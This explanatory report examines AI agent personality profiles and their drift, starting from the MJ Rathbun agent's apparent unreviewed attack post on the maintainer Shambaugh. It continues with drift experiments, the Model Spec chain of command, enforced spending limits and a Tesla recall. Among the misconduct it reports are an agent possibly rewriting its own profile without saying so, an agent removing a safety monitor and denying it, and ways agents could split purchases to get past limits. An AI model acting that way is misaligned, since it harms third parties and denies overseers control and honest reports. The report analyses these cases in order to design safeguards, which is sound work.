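The file has no line about asking before acting externally or taking care with public posts, and these omissions may matter as much as what it includes. Six of its lines, including those on opinions, brevity and swearing, closely match OpenClaw's "Molty prompt". That prompt includes an instruction to delete corporate-sounding rules, which could explain why the cautious lines are missing. However, there is no evidence that the prompt existed in February or that anyone used it on Rathbun, and both texts may have copied a third.

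By November 2026, OpenClaw had replaced the cautious lines in its default profile with one about checking before public actions "nobody asked for". That wording might not have stopped Rathbun, whose operator had asked it to blog.

### What the operator added

The operator had told Rathbun to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They also had it set its own reminders to check for replies. When Rathbun reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

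This instruction was about conduct and would have conflicted with the default's advice to ask when in doubt, so restoring the missing line to SOUL.md might have changed little. Without the blog, the same profile might have produced only a rude comment under the rejected code.

The operator says nobody reviewed the post before it went up. If a person had read it first, the attack might never have got beyond a draft. (The operator's account reads "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is almost certainly missing.) When Rathbun passed on the angry reactions, the operator says their whole response was "you should act more professional". This addressed only the agent's manner, so the agent could have followed it and still published an attack.

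The profile thus gave the agent a combative attitude, the instructions gave it a place to publish and a reason not to ask, and what it published stayed up because nobody reviewed it. The model's contribution is unknown because the operator switched between models from several companies, and models differ considerably in how often they take risky actions.

### Shambaugh's odds

All of this assumes that the operator is telling the truth. Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his own odds for each.

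He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone directing or approving it. Rathbun worked at regular intervals day and night and produced posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched them. Its posts read like AI text and use straight apostrophes, while the operator's own post has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes. Rathbun also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll, and there was little reason to expect the post to spread so widely.

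Another 20% goes to the possibility that the operator ordered the attack, or watched it happen and approved. The operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole account, including SOUL.md. They were able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and the only logs are of its activity on GitHub. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, which might suggest a motive, although Shambaugh thinks it was more likely an unconnected opportunist.

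The last 5% is for a human posing as an AI. No agent was known to have done anything like this before. Shambaugh also cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The evidence against a human impostor is stronger than the evidence for choosing between the other two explanations. An agent can work on its own for three nights after a single message telling it to hit back. The main reasons to doubt that there was such a message are the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive. The 75% estimate is therefore a judgement by a careful investigator who was also the target, and another reasonable person could put it at 60%.

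### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

If the agent did act alone, the operator may have written its profile to be combative, or Rathbun may have made it combative by editing it. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator added several lines and the agent changed others.

The operator can't say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, they assume that some "configuration drift" occurred after they connected the agent to Moltbook. Shambaugh's evidence that the agent edited the file itself includes this statement, the file's instructions allowing it to do so, and the many lines that read like AI writing. But if those lines came from the Molty prompt or something like it, they could all have been added in one deliberate rewrite.

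There are also signs that a person wrote parts of the file. A model would be unlikely to write "Your a scientific programming God" or misspell "amendment" in the line about free speech. The "Don't stand down" line has no mistakes, but in Shambaugh's copy of the file it has curly apostrophes, like the operator's post, while the other lines have straight ones. This weakly suggests that the line came from a different source, since apostrophes can also change when someone pastes text from one program into another.

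A post on Rathbun's blog about its configuration leaves unclear whether the agent wrote the file itself: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

One case can't establish which line, if any, caused the attack. The public doesn't know how many agents with similar files had their code refused and moved on, because nobody writes about those cases. A researcher could learn more by simulating the refusal a few hundred times, with and without "Don't stand down", and with and without a blog. The line would matter a great deal if 30 of 100 agents with it published an attack, compared with 5 of 100 without it, but it would hardly matter if only 6 of the agents with it did.

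### How an agent drifts

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's personality or conduct that nobody decided on. It may or may not have happened to Rathbun, but it can happen when an agent writes what it has learned from the results of its actions into its profile or memory. The next session then starts from the altered text.

Suppose Dana tells the travel agent in March that its messages are too long. The agent adds "keep messages under 30 words" to its profile, which leaves no room for refund terms. In April, Dana approves ten purchases in a row, and the agent adds a note that Dana trusts its choices. In June, an airline cancels a flight. The agent follows both entries, buys a non-refundable seat without asking, and reports the purchase in eleven words. Each update was reasonable when the agent made it, but Dana had agreed only to shorter messages.

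Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes drift in these terms, as small, sensible updates that add up to behaviour nobody authorised. The paper argues that memory is harder to govern than a profile, and gives a formula for the difference:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05)

Tallam sets these values between 0 and 1. For memory they are 0.70, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.55, which gives 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60 = 0.61. A profile changes faster but is easy to read and restore, so its load is only 0.02. The inputs are illustrative, not measured, so the formula mainly restates the argument. The argument is sound, because anyone can compare two versions of SOUL.md line by line, but reading a thousand notes won't show which will influence the next purchase.

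### Putting the old profile back

If memory carries a personality forward, restoring an earlier profile won't fully restore the agent. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1-mini under four conditions:

- The control had a careful profile and no memories.
- The edit-only agent had a decisive profile, with few caveats, and no memories.
- The edit-and-memory agent had the decisive profile and memories from practice conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence.
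- The reverted agent had the careful profile again but kept those memories.

Each agent then answered five questions about ambiguous business decisions: a security patch, a suspicious payment, a data breach, a supplier's contract and an urgent software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers.

| Score | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
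| Bias towards action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Match with current profile | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

To find how much of the change survived, Tallam divided the remaining shift in decisive style by the original shift:

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 ÷ 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the decisive style therefore remained after the careful profile was restored. Someone who checked only the profile would have thought the agent was back to normal.

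The experiment is very small. Each score appears to be an average over five answers, so a five-point change in one answer's score would move the 5.4 by a whole point and the ratio by 0.2. The agents also gave only advice and took no actions.

A bigger problem is that the memories recorded users' preference for quick, confident answers. An agent that reads such notes and answers quickly may just be doing what its users want, whatever profile it had when it took the notes. To separate the effect of the earlier profile from that of the users' preferences, Tallam would have needed another agent that had the same conversations under the careful profile from the start. If that agent also became decisive, the earlier profile would have had no effect of its own.

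In a second pilot without such pointed memories, Tallam gave GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same four conditions, ten tasks and 50 stored questions and answers about general technical subjects, which the agents had not written. Software then measured how far each answer's meaning was from the control's. For both models, the reverted agent kept nearly 80% of the distance, on average.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the memories had nothing to do with being decisive. Tallam concedes that adding any text to a prompt can change the answers, and that the pilot can't separate this effect from a lingering personality. Tallam also compared the control's answers with themselves, so their distance was zero by definition. Two separate runs of the same agent would usually differ a little, and the pilot didn't measure how much.

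In the travel agent's case, the cause matters less than the result. If Dana restores the profile from March but leaves the note about trusting the agent's choices, the agent may well keep buying without asking.

### Agents that rewrote their own boundaries

Tallam changed the profiles by hand, whereas the pilot study *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, August 2026) let agents revise their own. It put 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 into a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. Their personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a current one that it could change, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals.

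Each agent rated its new memories for importance from 1 to 10. When the total reached a threshold, the software showed the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and the agent decided whether to revise its current profile.

Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The agents in this pilot did not generally drift towards hostility. In the one set of runs reported in detail, the ruthless agents mostly added boundaries about themselves and hardly any that protected others.

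Ng and colleagues don't take the additions as evidence of self-knowledge. Showing an agent its old and new profiles side by side may suggest to it that it should have changed, and training may have inclined the model to use this sort of language. The researchers sorted the boundaries into groups afterwards, without independent raters. Many agents also died of thirst before they could reflect.

A shorter experiment tested three thresholds with 25 agents each. Five agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. Eight of 75 agents is too few to show whether the threshold affects the direction of a change as well as its timing.

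The study defines drift narrowly, as a change in what the agent writes about itself. This isn't enough, because comparing versions of a profile can flag an agent when only the wording has changed, and can miss a change in conduct. In one run, an agent called Hale revised its profile five times and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception", but never completed a trade. Tallam's reverted agent still gave abnormal answers after its profile was back to normal.

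### Learning or unauthorised change

An agent that never changed would be a poor assistant, and some changes that nobody decided on are simply learning. After a year, for example, the agent should know that Dana likes aisle seats and hates connections in Frankfurt, though Dana won't have approved each of those notes.

Neither speed nor benefit distinguishes learning from unauthorised change. One overnight edit can do more damage than a year of small ones, and an agent that becomes more cautious by itself may save Dana money for months and then lose the one seat that mattered.

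Tallam suggests separating an agent's permission to act from its permission to change. For a personal agent, that points to a workable test in which a change counts as learning if it helps the agent do what the user has already asked for, in a way the user can see and reverse. The change is unauthorised if the agent gives itself more freedom to spend, publish or stay silent.

| Change in Dana's agent | Verdict |
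|---|---|
| It looks for aisle seats first, because Dana has chosen them five times | Learning. Dana sees the seat in every request and can pick another |
| It double-checks dates after booking a wrong one | Learning. It does the same job more carefully |
| It leaves out refund terms to keep messages short | Unauthorised. Dana asked for fewer words, not less information |
| It stops asking about purchases under £100, because Dana has approved the last twenty | Unauthorised. Saying yes twenty times isn't a request to stop being asked |

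The last verdict is stricter than the standard we apply to a good secretary, who often stops asking about small purchases after a while without formal permission. Most employers are grateful for this, but a secretary usually knows the employer well enough to notice irritation early, and could lose the job by guessing wrong. The agent can also ask: "You've approved the last twenty purchases under £100. Shall I stop checking?" If Dana says yes, the same change in conduct is no longer drift, because Dana chose it.

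Rathbun is a harder case because its profile included permission for the agent to edit it. If the agent added "Don't stand down" itself, the operator had allowed the agent to make edits but hadn't chosen that line. The profile also kept the default instruction to tell the user about any changes, so either Rathbun didn't report this one, the operator didn't keep track of it, or a person wrote the line.

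In any of these cases, "configuration drift" is too generous a description of what the operator did. They decided to let the agent rewrite its profile, publish without review and answer people without asking first. Even if they never decided that it should become combative, they are partly responsible for the changes they missed by choosing not to look.

Shambaugh argued on Hacker News that random drift would be worse than deliberate steering, because it would show how easily an agent can come to behave this way. That gives designers a good reason to care which it was, but it makes no difference to the person under attack. Dana can let an agent change and accept the risk of a wasted fare, but Rathbun's operator could not accept a risk to Shambaugh's reputation for him. The attack would have been just as wrong even if the operator had approved every word of the profile and it had never changed.

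## Limits on what a personality may decide

Only a constraint, meaning a rule that holds whatever the profile says, could have guaranteed that a person would read MJ Rathbun's posts before they went online. A trait such as caution only makes an action less likely. Suppose a cautious agent makes an unapproved purchase on 2% of the occasions when it has a reason to. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one such purchase in 100 occasions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the payment software refuses every charge the user hasn't approved, and the agent has no other way to pay, the chance is zero however cautious or bold the agent is.

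In a prompt, the sentence "Never buy anything without approval" is only text that the model reads along with its profile, so it works as a constraint only if the model follows it under every profile. Written rules are still worth having because software can't easily judge, for example, whether an apology to a client promises too much.

### An order of authority

An agent gets instructions from several sources that can conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks them in a "chain of command". OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, as Newsroom America reports. In this report's example, the developer is the travel agent's operator. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain also covers agents that must fill in missing details while controlling their effects on the world.

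| Level | Who can change a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Don't pursue goals of your own, such as avoiding shutdown |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The operator | Don't bring up other shops' products |
| User | The user or operator, by explicit instruction | Keep side effects small and report them |
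| Guideline | The user or operator, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

Web pages, emails and tool results have no authority of their own, so an airline's email can't order the agent to buy a seat.

The two lowest levels roughly separate how a model speaks from what it does. In an example from OpenAI, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implied that swearing is fine. The model would need an explicit instruction before it could be careless with the user's money. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level. It encourages developers who build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it.

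The weakness of this system is that it ranks instructions by who gave them, not by what they are about, so an operator's personality profile has the same rank as the operator's rules. OpenClaw even describes SOUL.md as its high-priority layer of instructions. A model could reasonably read a profile line such as "Act first and apologise later" as an explicit instruction, with the operator's authority, to be less careful about side effects. The ranking therefore gives users less protection from their own agent's profile than from instructions in a stranger's email.

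An operator who keeps the operating rules in a separate file can reduce this problem by stating there which file wins:

> SOUL.md decides how you sound. If anything in it conflicts with this file, follow this file and tell the user about the conflict.

The model may still not comply. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. It also reports that, a week before the latest revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

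### Scope, side effects and questions

OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant who works under an agreed scope. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop and ask.

In one example from the October 2025 version, a user asks the agent to arrange a business trip to London. The agent first proposes flights on certain dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The user can approve this whole scope at once, and the agent can then make several bookings without asking about each. OpenAI recommends storing the scope in fields such as "max_cost" and "allowed_tools" so that the platform can enforce it. Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms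 a new one.

The agent must stay within its scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. A bold agent will readily conclude that the user would want it to go further, but it can only ask for a wider scope.

Within its scope, the agent should prefer actions it can reverse. If a user asks it to clean up an inbox, for example, it should archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user a list of subscriptions before cancelling any.

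Under the rules on when to ask questions, the model should assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial ones. But if an instruction seems to contain a mistake, conflicts with the user's apparent aims or comes from an unclear source, the model should ask before doing anything with potentially serious consequences. If it doesn't know what the user wants, it should minimise the expected damage from errors that can't be undone.

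The version of 29 October 2026 adds that the model should check with the user when a new opportunity they might want comes up, according to Mowshowitz. An example would be the last seat on a flight. The model must also not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Under a new section on oversight, it must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, KIberblick reports.

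In the other direction, the principle on controlling side effects moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but mentions Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That is plausible, since a user could always agree to a larger budget. But the change makes it more important to define what counts as an explicit instruction. For example, "Just sort it out, I don't care how" sounds explicit, but a tired user who writes it probably isn't thinking about a non-refundable deposit.

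### Limits in the software

A limit in the payment software doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence. Before each charge, the software can check three things:

1. The price is within the limit for one purchase and for the month.
2. The airline's own data lists the fare as refundable, or the user has approved the purchase.
3. Any approval is for this exact fare and hasn't expired.

If a check fails, the software blocks the charge and notifies the agent that approval is required. Similarly, an email tool can send messages only to addresses on a list and save the rest as drafts.

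These limits have gaps. An agent with a £100 limit per purchase might split a £180 order in two, which is why the monthly limit matters. If the agent fills in the "refundable" field, an over-confident one can wrongly mark a purchase as refundable and pass the second check. An agent might also bypass the limits by paying through the browser with a card saved on a travel site. The operator has to block such payments or set the limit on the card itself.

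A user's limits can also be lost when one agent calls another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI, so an agent that calls a hotel-booking agent becomes that agent's user. The booking agent won't have the original user's limits unless someone passes them on. OpenAI's October 2025 rules require every sub-agent to work under the same scope, but an operator can enforce this more reliably by giving sub-agents no payment details of their own.

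Software checks also work poorly for judging content. A list of approved recipients stops an agent from writing to a stranger, but not from insulting a client on the list.

### Locking the profile

An agent can't rewrite its personality file if the operating system gives it read-only access. Users will still want changes, so the agent needs a way to suggest them. It can submit a new line for the software to show the user alongside the old text, and the change can take effect once the user approves it. The software keeps earlier versions so the user can restore one.

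OpenClaw advises keeping personality instructions "concise and versioned", but its Molty prompt has the agent rewrite SOUL.md and save it in one step, without showing the user what it removed. An operator can still have the agent rewrite the file but save the result as a draft.

Tallam's experiments suggest that locking a profile doesn't stop changes that come through memory, so the operator should store permissions outside the agent's notes as well. The agent may note that Dana approved twenty purchases, but the payment software should ignore the note.

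People can also make bad changes. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* attributes the antisemitic comments that xAI's chatbot Grok made in July 2025 to an unauthorised change to its system prompt. The risk framework that xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent such changes. A company can require a second employee to approve each change. Someone who runs an agent alone can't do this, but can at least wait a day before approving anything that affects money or public posts.

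### Testing after every change

Changes that seem to affect only an agent's manner can have other effects. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of its answers. According to its release notes, OpenAI withdrew the version in less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. The notes don't give a cause for the increase, but a developer who checked only answer length would have missed it.

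An operator should therefore repeat the conduct tests whenever the model or the personality profile changes, even if the profile edit only adds jokes. A model change may not be the operator's choice. For example, OpenAI plans to remove two GPT-5.6 models from its Work and Codex products on 23 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

The tests should cover both the agent and the software. To test the agent, the operator should simulate purchases with the payment checks switched off. To test the software, the operator switches the checks back on and submits forbidden purchases directly. This second test is needed because an agent that behaves perfectly in the first never triggers the checks, so a broken one can go unnoticed.

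A test with no violations doesn't rule out occasional ones. An agent that breaks a rule 3% of the time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of getting through 100 independent runs without breaking it. A hundred clean runs are therefore good evidence that the true rate is below about 3%, but a 3% rate over 200 real occasions a year would still mean six unapproved purchases. Tests can show that a new profile has made an agent much worse, but the payment check is still necessary.

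Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. The Model Spec addresses this with a root-level rule requiring the model to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Test results may therefore be less realistic if the operator's prompt says that no real money is involved.

### Driving styles

The same problem arises in cars. Tesla's driver-assistance software lets drivers choose a driving style, and in late 2021 the options were Chill, Average and Assertive. According to the car's menu, Assertive mode would follow other cars more closely, change lanes more often and might perform rolling stops. A rolling stop, in which a car passes a stop sign slowly without halting, is illegal.

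In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles over this rolling-stop feature. According to its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It did so only if the driver had enabled the feature, the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, which it disabled with a software update.

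Tesla had carefully written the conditions under which the Assertive style let the car roll through a stop sign, and many human drivers do the same at empty junctions. But those conditions depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and the people it might miss hadn't chosen that style. After the recall, the personality setting no longer affected whether the car stopped at stop signs, but drivers could still choose among styles.

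A setting can also be risky without including an openly illegal manoeuvre. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a faster mode called Mad Max that changed lanes more often. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws. The same month, the agency opened a broader investigation into traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using Tesla's software. That investigation wasn't limited to one driving style, so it isn't evidence that Mad Max caused the violations.

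There is no established rule for when an AI travel agent's persistent refund requests become harassment, so the operator has to set a limit, for example by allowing two follow-up messages and requiring approval for a third.

### What the law requires

Several laws limit human-like or manipulative AI, but few of their rules concern what an agent may do for its user.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A mascot that looks heartbroken when a user turns down an overpriced hotel is manipulative, but one expensive night probably isn't significant harm. A similar trick might fall under the ban if it led someone to empty their savings.

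The Act's transparency rules, which apply from August 2026, matter more for everyday agents. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This seems to cover a client who receives an email that an agent wrote and sent by itself. It is less clear whether the rule covers an email the user read and approved first.

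Chinese regulators first published their rules on human-like interaction as a draft in December 2025. The rules concern services that simulate a human personality to interact with people emotionally, and the draft barred providers from using emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. Such rules could apply to a companion that also shops for its user, but probably not to an agent that only books flights.

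Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot on a large online platform to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage a sale or purchase. This could apply to an agent that haggles over a second-hand bicycle while posing as a person, and a clear disclosure avoids the problem. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so an agent with a warm personality and a long memory might not be exempt.

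None of these laws requires an agent to ask before it spends its user's money, so that limit is left to designers and users.

### A bold agent under these limits

Suppose Dana's travel agent has a bold profile: "Move fast, commit to a plan and don't let a good option go." Dana has also set these limits, which the software enforces:

- The agent may buy refundable tickets for up to £500 each without asking.
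- Every non-refundable purchase needs Dana's approval.
- The agent may spend no more than £800 on one trip.
- It may tell clients on a list about delays, in a fixed message that identifies it as Dana's AI assistant.

The airline cancels the flight to Oslo. The agent finds the last seat on a flight that arrives at 13:10, in time for a meeting at 14:00. The seat costs £420 and isn't refundable, and the offer ends in ten minutes. The agent immediately tries to buy it. The payment software blocks the purchase and sends Dana a plain approval request with the price and refund terms from the airline's data.

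Dana doesn't answer. Meanwhile, the agent asks the airline about a free rebooking, finds a refundable £460 ticket that arrives at 15:30, and buys it. It also sends the client the fixed message about the delay. When Dana looks at the phone after fifteen minutes, the 13:10 seat is gone, but Dana can still reach Oslo that afternoon or cancel the new ticket.

The bold profile was useful here because a cautious agent with the same permissions might have only sent the approval request. The limits also had a drawback, because Dana would have bought the earlier seat and will now miss the first part of the meeting.

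Dana can change the limit for next time so that the agent may spend up to £500 on a non-refundable fare if a cancellation threatens a client meeting and Dana hasn't answered within five minutes. This exception belongs in the payment software, where Dana can see it, not in the profile as another adjective. It only permits the purchase, so a cautious agent might still let the seat go. If Dana wants the agent to buy the seat every time, the operating rules must require it.

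### The price of asking

Asking first is worthwhile if the expected loss from a wrong purchase is greater than the expected cost of waiting. For a seat that may sell out, the comparison is roughly:

p × L > (1 − p) × q × V

Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want the seat, L is the money they would lose on it, q is the chance that they won't answer in time, and V is what the seat is worth to them beyond its price.

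Suppose there is a 30% chance that Dana doesn't want the £420 seat, and a 60% chance that Dana won't answer in time. The expected loss from buying without asking is 0.3 × £420 = £126. If arriving on time for the meeting is worth £200 more than the fare, the expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × 0.6 × £200 = £84, so the agent should ask. If arriving on time is worth £1,000 more than the fare, the expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £420, so the agent should buy.

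The agent has to guess most of these numbers, and its personality can bias the guesses. A bold agent is likely to assume that the user wants the seat and that the meeting is important. An eager one may assume whatever lets it report good news. A fixed spending limit is cruder than the formula and will sometimes give the wrong answer, as it did for Dana, but the user chooses it in advance and it doesn't change with the agent's personality.

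Each request for approval also makes the next one less effective. OpenAI warns that asking for repeated confirmation of trivial actions can train users to approve everything automatically, and Zhang and colleagues' results on selective approval suggest the same. Suppose Dana reads nine in ten requests properly when an agent sends five a week, but only three in ten when it sends sixty. If one request each week contains a serious mistake, over ten weeks Dana will miss about one mistake at the lower rate and seven at the higher rate, so the agent that asks more often is more dangerous.

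The agent can therefore take small, reversible actions without asking and list them in a daily summary, with a button to undo each one. The software should also record how quickly Dana answers requests. If Dana approves a £420 fare one second after the request appears, the agent has permission to buy the ticket, but Dana probably hasn't read the refund terms.
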